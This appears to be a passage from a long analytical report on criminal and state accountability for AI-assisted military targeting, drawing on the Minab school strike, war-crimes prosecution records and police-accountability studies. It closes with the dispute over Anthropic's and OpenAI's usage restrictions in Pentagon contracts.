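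Captain Ernest Medina commanded Calley's company at My Lai. At his court-martial, the judge told the jurors they could convict only if Medina had actually known what his men were doing, and they acquitted him. This test was more favourable to the accused than the one the United States had applied to a defeated enemy.

Čelebići was a prison camp in Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Serb detainees. The ICTY's appeal judges held that a superior has reason to know if available information would give notice of possible crimes, even if the superior never read it. So if a log on the commander's own system points to wrongful approvals, not having opened it is no defence. But the judges did not hold superiors liable merely for failing to seek out such information, so a commander who never had anyone keep a log might be harder to convict.

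Lawyers generally read "should have known" in Article 28 of the Rome Statute to mean that military commanders cannot avoid liability by staying ignorant, because they have a duty to keep themselves informed. The test for civilian superiors is easier to evade, so a defence minister who never asks how officers approve targets is legally safer than a general who never asks.

The fourth element, the duty to act, became harder to prove in 2018. In 2002 Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, had sent his militia into the Central African Republic, where its members murdered, raped and looted. The ICC convicted him as their commander in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years, but the appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority thought the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of controlling troops in a foreign country. It held that a commander need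 not take every possible measure and may choose the one that least disrupts current operations, provided it can reasonably be expected to work.

A commander could cite the Bemba ruling to justify keeping a targeting program running during a campaign, but any measure chosen instead of stopping it must have a reasonable chance of success. A memo reminding officers that they are responsible would cause little disruption, but such a reminder did not make people check more in the recruitment experiment by Kupfer and colleagues. The comparison with Bemba, who was far from his troops, would also be weak for a commander who works down the corridor from the reviewers.

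### A quota, a known error rate and a wrong target

Suppose a system marks a schoolteacher as a militant. An officer spends 20 seconds on the entry, confirms that the target is male and approves a strike that kills the teacher at home. The commander has set a quota that leaves about 20 seconds per target. The commander has also read a report, which the officer has not seen, showing that one in ten of the system's targets is not a militant.

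The officer has probably committed no war crime under the Rome Statute, because he believed that the teacher was a militant. Even a recklessness standard might not make him liable unless he had other reasons to doubt the system. He may have committed a separate offence by breaking his army's rules.

Command responsibility requires an underlying crime by a subordinate. The officer acted in ignorance and committed no crime, so the commander is not liable under this doctrine, despite having had control, known about the errors and done nothing. Rethinking SLIC, a research project on international crimes, raises the same problem for autonomous weapons, since a robot that strikes civilians has no guilty mind. The "should have known" standard doesn't fill the gap, because it applies to commanders who were unaware of their subordinates' crimes, and the officer's error was not a crime.

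A prosecutor could instead argue that the commander committed the crime, because Article 25 covers someone who commits a crime through another person, "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". The clearest case is a commander who persuades a gunner that a hospital is an ammunition depot. The commander in the example has deceived no one and knows only that some people on the list are civilians, not that this particular man is a teacher.

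Probability could help the prosecution here. If each target has an independent one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that a list of n targets contains at least one error is

1 − 0.9ⁿ.

The chance that at least one civilian dies is 10 percent for one target, 65 percent for ten and 99.5 percent for fifty. A civilian's death is therefore only a possibility in a single strike but practically certain across a list of fifty, where the commander is plausibly "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events".

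A defence lawyer would reply that the commander wanted to hit militants, and that knowing some strikes will hit the wrong people, as every commander of a large campaign does, doesn't turn the campaign into an attack on civilians. This reply is strong for a commander who verified targets as well as circumstances allowed, but weaker for one whose quota made verification impossible. The Galić judges would probably have found it easier to hold the commander responsible, since the commander foresaw the deaths and accepted them. They also held that attacks which hit civilians and military targets without distinction may count as attacks on civilians. No court seems to have decided whether a known error rate can establish intent under Article 30.

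Liability changes if the officer knew more:

| What the officer knew | Officer's liability | Commander's liability for the officer's crime |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the system | Probably none | None, because there is no crime |
| Knew that one target in ten was wrong, and did not check | Only if recklessness is enough | Only if the officer's act is a crime |
| Recognised the teacher and approved anyway | War crime | Liable if the commander knew or should have known of such crimes and did too little |

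The commander's direct liability is equally uncertain in all three cases, because it depends on the commander's own state of mind. Command responsibility works best in the last case, where an officer knowingly does wrong, and worst in the first, which a high quota and a trusted machine are most likely to produce.

### Whether human mistakes leave the same gap

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller argues that human soldiers already leave a gap of this kind. In a 2023 article defending autonomous weapons, he points out that a soldier commits no crime by attacking a civilian vehicle in the genuine belief that it is an enemy tank, or by firing a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. Heller considers a gap created by autonomous weapons a concern only if it is larger than the existing one. He expects machines to misidentify fewer targets because they lack human emotions and many human biases.

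Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that the accountability gap exists but rejects the comparison between humans and autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Armies mostly combine people and machines instead of replacing one with the other. People choose and label the data behind a system like Lavender, and its recommendations then shape what other people decide, so it is increasingly hard to separate human error from machine error. There are also few statistics on human targeting errors to compare with a machine's record.

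Bo also objects that armies often use the word "mistake" for failures they could have foreseen. Bo quotes the law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan on how responsibility disappears. The person who prepares a target may feel pressure from the commander to give an unrealistic casualty estimate, while the commander may believe the estimate was sound. When civilians die, each can blame someone else's part of the process.

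Under current law, Heller is largely right. The teacher's death would have been no more criminal if the officer had trusted a human informant. But it matters whether "larger" refers to the rate of mistakes or their number. Suppose human analysts produce 100 targets and get 20 wrong, while software produces 1,000 and gets 100 wrong. The error rate has halved, but five times as many people die from mistakes for which nobody is criminally responsible.

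AI might also narrow the gap in criminal responsibility, because a commander may well have a measured error rate for a program but rarely has one for an informant. Having that figure makes it harder for the commander to deny knowing the risk, which could support a conviction if the court accepts recklessness as a sufficient mental state.

Bo expects criminal law to shift towards punishing people for taking foreseeable risks and for failing to supervise. Punishing failures to supervise could be difficult under the Rome Statute. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains that liability for committing a crime by failing to act seems limited to crimes defined by a result, such as death. The Rome Statute defines unlawful attacks by conduct, such as directing an attack, whereas Additional Protocol I requires death or serious injury.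 This is mainly a problem with a human on the loop, who may do nothing while the weapon attacks, because a human in the loop has at least acted by approving the attack.

### Why blame may fall on the nearest person

Courts could also err in the opposite direction and convict someone who had little control. Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish found that as automation took over more of the flying, responsibility for aircraft accidents still fell mainly on the pilots. Bo notes a similar tendency in some accidents involving autonomous cars.

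In *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Khyati Singh makes the same complaint about targeting, arguing that the final operator becomes legally responsible for outcomes "they could not realistically predict or prevent". This is overstated for war crimes, because an operator who honestly believed the machine's output lacks the required mental element, but that belief offers less protection against lesser charges.

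US military prosecutors can charge a service member with dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, they have to show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They do not have to show intent to hit civilians.

If the officer in the example were American, and the manual required a full review of every target, a 20-second review would be good evidence of dereliction. The commander may have neglected duties too, but prosecutors would first have to identify a duty that the quota breached. The manual should protect civilians, but it could then mainly protect the commander, who could point out that the officer was supposed to follow it.

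The approving officer serves as a moral crumple zone only if someone wants to assign blame. An army that doesn't want an inquiry can leave both the officer and the commander alone.

### What lawyers have concluded about Minab

At the Minab school, as in the teacher's case, the people who approved the target apparently did not know what it was. Lawyers who have published analyses largely agree that the strike broke the laws of war. Boothby concludes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) that the strike appears to have breached the rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined Additional Protocol I, but Boothby considers these rules binding on all states.

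In *The Iranian School Strike* (Opinio Juris, 2026), Gabor Rona argues that the strike almost certainly violated the duty to take precautions. Rona does not think proportionality is at issue, because the attackers expected no civilian harm to weigh against a military advantage. The US government could respond with its position that a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful satisfies the duty to distinguish civilian from military targets. But that belief is hard to defend as reasonable when the target was a fixed building that had visibly been a school for about a decade.

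There is less agreement on whether anyone committed a war crime:

- Boothby says that the strike was one only if someone intentionally directed it at civilians or civilian objects with the required knowledge.
- Just Security's analysis finds that the known facts fall well short of the Rome Statute's standard, because nobody in the targeting chain appears to have known that the building was a school.
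- Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, argues that recklessness could be enough. More than 100 US-based experts in international law took the same position in a joint statement in April. Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Education under attack during conflict* (2026) likewise notes that recklessness "has been considered an appropriate standard".
- Bo goes furthest, in Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). A gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness, and Bo thinks this failure was so obvious that the people responsible could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk.

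Bo's inference seems too quick. People who trusted the database, or who thought Maven was checking it for them, might have failed just as badly without noticing any risk. In earlier research, Bo explains why such people often do not meet even a recklessness standard.

The case for recklessness is stronger against the commanders who, according to CNN's sources, bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. According to Just Security's analysis, command responsibility is unlikely unless commanders received a specific warning about the school. The reported warnings were general, so they would not prove that anyone knew about it. But recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and a commander who reads that target data is severely out of date has reason to think some targets may have become civilian.

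Kumar suggests that investigators also ask whether anyone consulted the US no-strike list for Minab, if there was one. If there was no list, striking on a school day may have been reckless.

Just Security's analysis also applies Article 28's "consciously disregarded" test to all commanders, but that test is only for civilian superiors. For a military commander, it is enough that he should have known of the crime. This lower standard may not help a prosecutor, who would still have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime. If nobody below the commanders knew or suspected that the building was a school, a prosecutor could rely only on the commanders' direct liability.

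The timing of the missiles could also matter. Three hit the school compound, according to Just Security. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second hit. If someone in the US military learned between missiles that children were there and could have stopped the next one, the defence of honest mistake would no longer cover any later strike. There is no public evidence of this, and the military may have programmed all three missiles in advance.

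Natali Gbele, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), objects to the Pentagon's label of "human error" because AI may have shaped what the humans saw. Gbele argues that commanders who use AI to choose targets must verify the system's reliability as well as the target, and that having a person make the final decision does not satisfy this duty. This is a sensible reading of the duty to take precautions. Under it, showing that a state broke the law would be easier, but showing that an individual committed a crime would not necessarily be.

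According to Just Security's analysis, dereliction of duty is the most realistic charge if investigators can trace the outdated entry to a particular person's failure. But Article 92 applies only to people in uniform. An officer who should have checked the entry could be charged under it, but a civilian analyst who should have updated the entry or a civilian leader who cut the staff could not. Elish's worry applies here, because the easiest failure to prove may be that of someone who had little influence over how the system worked.

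### Which courts could hear a case

American courts-martial clearly have jurisdiction over the service members involved. The military code does not define specific war crimes, so prosecutors generally charge ordinary offences such as murder or manslaughter. Kumar quotes the retired military lawyer Brian Cox, who says that applying these offences to targeting decisions is like forcing a square peg through a round hole. A federal war crimes statute also covers civilians, but it excludes deaths from collateral damage or a lawful attack. It also lets the secretaries of defence and state give their views on any prosecution.

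The ICC can normally act only if the crime took place on the territory of a member state or the accused is a national of one. Neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Iran could accept the Court's jurisdiction by declaration, but it does not appear to have done so, and a declaration could also expose Iranian officials to investigation. The UN Security Council can refer a case involving non-members, but the United States could veto a referral.

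Gaza is different because the ICC treats Palestine as a member state, although Israel disputes the Court's jurisdiction. In November 2024 the judges issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant, the former defence minister. One of the allegations is intentionally directing attacks against civilians. The judges named both men as civilian superiors on that charge, so prosecutors would have to meet the harder of Article 28's two knowledge tests. Even where the ICC has jurisdiction, it must leave a case to national courts that are genuinely willing and able to handle it.

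Other countries can try grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions wherever they took place, and Iran could bring charges under its own law. In practice, any of these countries would usually need custody of the suspect.

### What state responsibility adds

A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Article 25 of the Rome Statute does not affect this responsibility. Under general international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces. A claimant has to prove only that the state broke an obligation, such as the duty to take feasible precautions, not that any particular officer had a guilty mind.

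This fits Minab better than criminal law does. The analyst's isolated note, the outdated database entry and the bypassed warnings involved different people, and perhaps none of them knew enough to be guilty of a war crime, but they all worked for the same state. Human Rights Watch similarly says the findings reveal a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

A responsible state owes full reparation, which Kumar says includes compensation and rehabilitation. The payments the United States sometimes makes to victims' families do not meet this standard, because they are voluntary and the United States makes them without admitting wrongdoing. A responsible state also has to investigate possible war crimes by its forces and prosecute them where appropriate.

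Enforcing the obligation is difficult. Victims generally depend on their government to bring a claim, and the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction. Iran sued the United States there after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Iran had based its case partly on a 1955 treaty with the United States, which announced in 2018 that it was withdrawing from the treaty.

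Compensation also comes from public funds rather than from the officer or the commander, so it gives them a reason to check targets only if their government counts the strike against them.

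## How often anyone is punished

In the checking model used for Gaza, a self-interested reviewer checks a recommendation only if q, the chance of punishment for a wrongful approval, is high enough. Nobody has measured q for people who approve an AI system's recommendations. The closest substitutes are records of soldiers and police officers accused of unlawful violence, mostly in person and without AI. These cases should be easier to prosecute than wrongful approvals because what the accused knew is usually clearer, so the records probably overstate a reviewer's risk of punishment.

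### American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan

In 1974, after the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon began requiring each branch of the military to keep a central collection of war crimes reports. When journalists from the podcast In the Dark asked for these collections, the Navy said its collection was empty. Pulitzer Center's *The War Crimes That the Military Buried* (2024) describes how the journalists spent four years suing for documents and searching news archives, human rights reports and files on detainee abuse to build their own database.

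The journalists counted violence by US service members, and deaths in US custody, that the military had taken seriously enough to investigate. They found 781 cases with more than 1,800 alleged victims. Investigators dismissed at least 65 percent because they did not believe a crime had taken place. In 151 cases, they found probable cause for a crime, a breach of the rules of engagement or an unjustified use of force. Those cases involved 572 alleged perpetrators, and courts convicted 130 of them, or 23 percent. Fewer than one in five of the alleged perpetrators received any confinement, and the median sentence was eight months. Commanders dealt with many of the others through demotions, reprimands or extra duty, and almost never faced consequences for what their subordinates had done.

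One of the cases was Haditha, the Iraqi town where Marines killed 24 civilians in 2005. Four Marines faced murder charges. The charges against three of them collapsed, and the fourth, the squad leader, pleaded guilty to negligent dereliction of duty. A judge lowered his rank, aTpunishment his lawyer compared to a parking ticket. The same offence is the most realistic charge over Minab, according to Just Security's analysis.

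The real conviction rate may be lower than 23 percent, because the military keeps records of convictions longer and releases them more freely than records of dismissals and acquittals. According to Jacobin's *The Pentagon Is Missing Comprehensive War-Crime Reports* (2024), a government audit found that Central Command was missing a year's worth of records that could include war crimes allegations. The Army told the journalists that it holds soldiers "to the highest standards of personal conduct", but none of the services accepted the journalists' offer to go through the findings.

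### Strikes from a distance

The database excludes drone killings because the authorities do not usually treat them as crimes. These killings are the cases most like approving an action on a screen, and recorded punishments for them are even rarer.

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport, US forces tracked a white Toyota through the city for about eight hours. They mistook the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, for a bomber and fired a missile that killed him and nine relatives, seven of them children. Ahmadi worked for an American aid organisation. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, which its top general called "righteous", but admitted the mistake on 17 September.

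The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought the child was easy to miss at the time. He found no violation of the law and left any discipline to commanders. Two senior generals recommended no discipline, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice in December 2021.

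An honest mistake is usually not a war crime, so Said may well have been right about the law. But the Pentagon also ruled out negligence, which would have been enough for a charge of dereliction. Kenneth McKenzie, one of the two generals who advised against discipline, had headed the command that carried out the strike and had publicly accepted responsibility for it.

The Kabul strike was an unusually public example of a common outcome. The journalist Azmat Khan obtained the Pentagon's own assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from the air war against ISIS. Khan's New York Times investigation, listed in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, describes "scant accountability", and none of the assessments included a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. In July 2016, US forces reported killing 85 fighters near a Syrian hamlet, but they had bombed houses. Some strikes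 were surely lawful and some reports were probably wrong, but an officer who approved strikes in that campaign had little reason to expect punishment for a bad one.

### Australia's special forces

In 2016 the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force (IGADF) appointed Paul Brereton, a judge and reserve general, to examine rumours about special forces in Afghanistan. The public version of his report, IGADF (2021), found "credible information" of 23 incidents in which soldiers unlawfully killed a total of 39 people. "Credible information" means, roughly, reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, which is far short of a finding of guilt. The report identified 25 perpetrators, counting accessories, and recommended that police investigate 19 people. Brereton examined another 28 incidents in detail and found the allegations about them unsubstantiated.

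Most of the victims in the 23 incidents were prisoners, and none of the incidents involved a disputable decision in the heat of battle. Some patrol commanders reportedly ordered junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner to get their first kill, a practice called "blooding". Soldiers then put a weapon or radio beside the body before the official photographs, to make the dead man look like a fighter.

Brereton placed most of the blame on patrol commanders, who were corporals and sergeants. He found no evidence that the officers above them knew of the crimes or were recklessly indifferent to them, and he did not think those officers had failed to take reasonable steps. But he thought they bore "moral command responsibility", because in his view commanders answer for whatever happens under their command, even if they knew nothing and were not at fault. He also found that commanders had contributed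 indirectly to the crimes, for instance by embellishing reports and accepting soldiers' stories without question.

Patricia Gossman of Human Rights Watch objected, in an interview published by KPBS (2020), that ignorance was no excuse because commanders should have known about such abuses. The report partly supports this objection. By late 2012 or 2013, some officers at least suspected that soldiers carried items to plant on bodies, although they apparently believed the purpose was to avoid questions about lawful killings. Officers who tried to regain control of their troops were ostracised, often without support from their superiors. However, troop commanders were usually posted some distance from the compounds being searched and could not see what happened there.

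The officers were punished by losing medals. According to AAP's *Military leaders stripped of medals over Afghan claims*, Brereton recommended removing awards from commanders at the troop, squadron and task-group levels. The defence minister, Richard Marles, wrote to the officers concerned in 2024, but said in *Statement on the closure of the Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (Marles, 2024) that privacy law prevented him from disclosing the outcomes. The Express Tribune's *Australia strips military officers of war medals over Afghanistan war crimes* reports that fewer than ten officers lost medals. Angus Campbell, who was Middle East commander during some of the alleged crimes and later headed the defence force, kept his because the recommendation did not cover his position.

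Prosecutions have been slow. Moraitis, in *Director-General’s Opening Statement, Budget Estimates 2026-27*, reports that the agency created to pursue the cases has opened 53 investigations, of which 39 are no longer active and ten continue. Two former soldiers face six murder charges between them, and no court has convicted anyone. Police arrested the first, Oliver Schulz, in 2023 over a killing in 2012, and his trial is due in February 2027, according to Opinio Juris' *Australia’s ‘Most Decorated’ Soldier Charged with Five War Crimes of Murder* (2026). They arrested the second, the decorated soldier Ben Roberts-Smith, in April 2026. He denies the charges, according to The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime': Roberts-Smith argues* (2026).

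Veterans and their supporters complain that the delay is unfair to the soldiers. In The Nightly's *Ten years after war crimes investigations began, pressure builds for veterans*, one politician says the authorities should either charge the soldiers or clear them. Part of the difficulty comes from how Brereton broke the soldiers' code of silence. His team conducted 510 interviews on the understanding that no court could use what people said. This probably revealed crimes that would otherwise have stayed hidden, but investigators then had to find separate evidence for a trial.

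### Britain's special forces

British military police examined 675 allegations from Afghanistan in Operation Northmoor, which ran from 2014 to 2019 and cost about £10 million. They referred nobody for prosecution. A separate investigation, Operation Cestro, examined a 2012 night raid in which a soldier shot dead a 12-year-old boy and three teenagers. Their families said the four were unarmed and drinking tea. The police referred three soldiers to prosecutors, who decided in 2015 that there was too little evidence to charge them.

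The public inquiry that the government set up in December 2022 commissioned Alan Pughsley, a former chief constable, to review the police work. Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up* reports that he considered Cestro basically sound but found that Northmoor had closed too early, while investigators were still interviewing Afghan witnesses. The inquiry's own *Independent Report finds serious failings in Royal Military Police investigation* summarises his view that Northmoor was a "failed investigation", with weak leadership and too few resources. Pughsley did not conclude that a better investigation would have led to prosecutions. His report is preliminary, and he will revise it after hearing from Northmoor's staff.

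The inquiry has also heard evidence that senior officers knew of the suspicions early. Dawn's *Ex-officer tells inquiry UK military committed ‘war crimes’ in Afghanistan* reports that an officer known as N1466, who was responsible for operations at special forces headquarters, became suspicious in 2011 of how many detainees one unit was killing. Daily Times reports his evidence that he told the director of special forces, who ordered only a review of tactics. N1466 went to the authorities in 2015.

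Other obstacles may have been deliberate. A military police investigator has accused senior officers of obstructing a murder case and keeping key evidence from being examined (Overton, 2026, *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry*). Most of the SAS personnel whom the inquiry approached have refused to answer its questions (Overton, 2026, *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings*). The inquiry has not yet ruled on whether there was a cover-up or whether any killing was unlawful.

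### Israeli investigations since October 2023

The best-known count of Israeli cases comes from Action on Armed Violence (AOAV), a London monitoring group that examined 52 incidents between October 2023 and June 2025 that the military had acknowledged or international media had reported. In 46 of them, or 88 percent, the military had either closed the case without holding anyone accountable or left it unresolved, according to Osman's *Israel closes 8 in 9 war crime allegations without charges*. The Independent's *88% of Israeli war crimes investigations end without charges, watchdog says* is misleading because it counts the unresolved cases as closed. These included the deaths of at least 112 people queueing for flour in February 2024, according to AURDIP's *Israel closes 88% of cases of alleged war crimes or abuse*.

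The military's own numbers are larger. i24NEWS's *IDF investigates 5 incidents in which civilians were killed during Gaza war* (2026) reports that the military's fact-finding body had reviewed about 150 "exceptional operational incidents" by August 2026. +972 Magazine's *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended* counted at least 72 more criminal investigations that had not gone through that body. Two had produced convictions for offences against Palestinians, one of them for abusing detainees at the Sde Teiman detention facility. The military's chief lawyer dropped charges against five other soldiers accused of abuse there. Amnesty International condemned that decision in *Israel/OPT*.

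The Israeli military says it does investigate and prosecute. PBS's *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* reports that the military opened criminal investigations into the deaths of Rajab, a young girl, and of a group of Palestinian paramedics. It decided against criminal action over the deaths of four Doctors Without Borders staff. The military's chief lawyer, Itay Offir, has said it indicted a "fair number" of soldiers over their conduct in Gaza. But The Jerusalem Post's *IDF indicted a 'fair number' of soldiers over Gaza conduct* notes that the army had not said how many or for what, and the offences could range from violence to theft.

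The Israeli army can discipline officers quickly when it chooses to. In April 2024 its drones killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, six of them foreigners. Within days the army had dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders. But there seems to be no public report of anyone being convicted of a crime for approving an air strike in Gaza.

### Pardons and dismissals

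Governments also influence q by what they do after a conviction, or before a trial. In 2019 President Trump pardoned three US Army officers accused of murder on operations:

- Michael Behenna, convicted of killing an Iraqi detainee, was already on parole.
- Clint Lorance had served about six years of a 19-year sentence for ordering his men to fire on Afghan villagers, two of whom died.
- Mathew Golsteyn was awaiting trial over the killing of a suspected Afghan bomb-maker, so a court never decided whether he was guilty.

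The White House said that presidents had long given second chances to deserving people in uniform, and that Trump wanted to give soldiers "the confidence to fight". The second reason assumes that fear of prosecution affects what soldiers do, and people who want more prosecutions believe this too. Trump thought the fear was making soldiers hesitate when they should fight, but a pardon for murder also reassures soldiers who have no lawful reason to fire. Members of Lorance's platoon had testified against him, and his pardon may have taught other soldiers that reporting an officer is not worth the trouble.

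In February 2025 Hegseth, who had campaigned for some of these pardons as a television host, dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. He said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and were not "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief". Military lawyers review strikes and help prosecute crimes, and junior ones could reasonably conclude from the dismissals that objecting is bad for a career. No study has measured whether they object less often now. A government may choose its senior advisers, and the replacements may be equally good lawyers.

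Britain's government says it fully supports the inquiry, but LBC reports that the defence secretary, John Healey, has also written to special forces personnel to tell them that the government "has your back".

### Police shootings and body cameras

Police in the United States shoot and kill about 1,000 people a year. Philip Stinson, a criminologist at Bowling Green State University, tracks prosecutions mainly through news reports and court records. By mid-2020 he had found 110 officers charged with murder or manslaughter for shooting someone on duty since 2005. Forty-two had been convicted, often of a lesser offence, 50 had not been convicted, and 18 cases were pending. If police shot and killed about 15,000 people in that period, prosecutors brought charges in fewer than one in a hundred cases. A large majority of the shootings may have been lawful. Many of the people killed were armed,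 and American law generally allows an officer to shoot if a reasonable officer would have seen a threat to life.

Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock randomly assigned body cameras to about half of 2,224 police officers in Washington, DC. Their results, published in 2019, showed very small and statistically insignificant effects on the use of force, civilian complaints and court outcomes.

Recording alone therefore did little in Washington, although the trial does not show why. The officers may already have been behaving well, or those without cameras may have been more careful because they often worked beside colleagues who had them. Officers also may not have expected anyone to watch the footage and act on it. Similarly, a reviewer has little to fear from an approval log that only a satisfied commander reads.

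Control over the recording may matter too. Barak Ariel and colleagues (2016) compared ten trials of police body cameras and found that use of force fell by 37 percent where officers followed the rules on when to film, but rose by 71 percent where officers decided for themselves. They made this comparison after seeing that the overall results were mixed, so it is suggestive at best.

### What a low conviction rate can mean

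These records count different things, so the rows below are not directly comparable.

| Record | Starting count | Charged | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| US troops, Iraq and Afghanistan | 781 investigated cases | No reliable total | 130 people |
| Australian special forces | 53 investigations | 2 people | None so far |
| British forces, Northmoor | 675 allegations | None | None |
| Israeli forces, investigations counted by +972 Magazine | At least 72 investigations | No published total | 2 cases |
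| US police, 2005 to mid-2020 | About 15,000 fatal shootings | 110 people | 42 people |

None of these rates is q. Let a be the share of allegations that end in punishment, t the share that are true, and d the share of wrongful acts that anyone reports. Out of 1,000 wrongful acts, people report 1,000 × d. These make up a share t of all allegations, so there are 1,000 × d / t allegations, of which a share a end in punishment. If only guilty people are punished, then

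q = a × d / t.

The same conviction rate is compatible with near impunity and with strict enforcement. Suppose 5 percent of allegations end in punishment. If half of the allegations are true and people report one wrongful act in five, q is 2 percent. If only a tenth are true and every wrongful act leads to an allegation, q is 50 percent. In the first Gaza example, where checking was worthwhile only if q was above 5 percent, a reviewer would approve everything unread at 2 percent and would check at 50 percent.

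Lawful conduct cannot explain most of the attrition in In the Dark's 151 cases, because military investigators had already found probable cause or unjustified force. Weak evidence could, because a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. In Australia, the Office of the Special Investigator's *Opening statements by AFP Commissioner and OSI Director of Investigations* attributes the end of the 39 inactive cases to evidence too weak to send to prosecutors. That is plausible for killings in remote villages more than a decade ago, but the evidence is weak partly because soldiers concealed what had happened.

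Allegations can succeed in a civil court, where the standard of proof is lower, long before anyone has proved them in a criminal court. Roberts-Smith sued three newspapers for defamation over their reports about him. In 2023 a federal judge found that, on the balance of probabilities, he had murdered or been complicit in the murder of four Afghan men, and he lost his appeal in 2025. The finding is not a criminal conviction, and a jury may reach a different result on the evidence before it.

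The British inquiry is trying to test the official accounts independently. Ordinary forensic evidence is no longer available, so experts are comparing soldiers' reports with photographs taken after the raids. According to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Inquiry Newsletter Update March 2026* (2026), they will examine where the dead were wounded, compare the number of bodies with the number of weapons, and check whether the same weapon appears in more than one raid, which would suggest that soldiers had planted it. Such findings could distinguish a lawful killing from a false report, which a count of convictions cannot do.

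Investigation records are the best evidence of impunity. They show whether police interviewed the obvious witnesses, who closed the case, and what reasons they gave. Judged by these records, Northmoor looks worse than Cestro, even though neither led to a charge. Outsiders cannot judge Minab the same way while the Pentagon withholds its review.

### Whether punishment changes later conduct

The clearest evidence comes from a 2023 study of civilian complaints against Chicago police. Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach found that officers committed less misconduct after investigators upheld a complaint against them. They found no sign that the officers had just moved to quieter duties or stopped doing their jobs, and thought the officers improved partly because they were concerned about pay and promotion. Most of the penalties were far milder than prison, so an operator might change reviewers'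 behaviour without criminal trials.

Evidence about states is less direct. Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink (2010) compared 100 countries that had moved towards democracy or emerged from civil war, and found less repression in those that had prosecuted officials for human rights abuses. But a government willing to prosecute its own officials may be less repressive for other reasons, and statistical controls can only partly rule these out. Research on ordinary crime generally finds that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence. If that holds for reviewers, reliably reprimanding them for careless approvals may deter carelessness more than long prison terms that are rarely imposed.

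Fear of investigation can also lead people to hide their actions. Brereton thought that Australian soldiers probably first planted weapons to avoid questions when a man they had lawfully shot turned out to be unarmed. Some of them later did the same to conceal murders.

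## Limits set by AI suppliers and by the AI system itself

Reprimands and prosecutions work only if the operator or its government is willing to impose them. If neither is, a check on harmful approvals has to come from somewhere the operator doesn't fully control. The company that supplies the AI can refuse to sell it for certain uses, and a developer can train the AI system to refuse certain instructions. In the model N × R × H, either measure would add a chance of refusal before a recommendation reaches the reviewer.

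### What Anthropic refused to allow

American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, which became known as its red lines.

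On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, a designation Congress created to guard against sabotage by adversaries, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. He accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

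Anthropic gave different reasons for the two red lines. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), its chief executive called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He said fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but today's AI was "simply not reliable enough" for them. A reliability test protects soldiers and bystanders from a faulty weapon, but it does little against an operator who wants to kill civilians, since a more reliable weapon would serve that operator better. Amodei did add that fully autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist.

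The red lines were also only contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not alter or shut down a model once it had handed it over, and it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. A safeguard in the government version gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores, so it would have learned of a breach only if somebody told it. Even asking questions was risky. When an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about one operation, the Pentagon later cited the question in its case against the company, although Amodei had told officials that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

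### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. But the contract permits "all lawful purposes", the wording that Anthropic had turned down, and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

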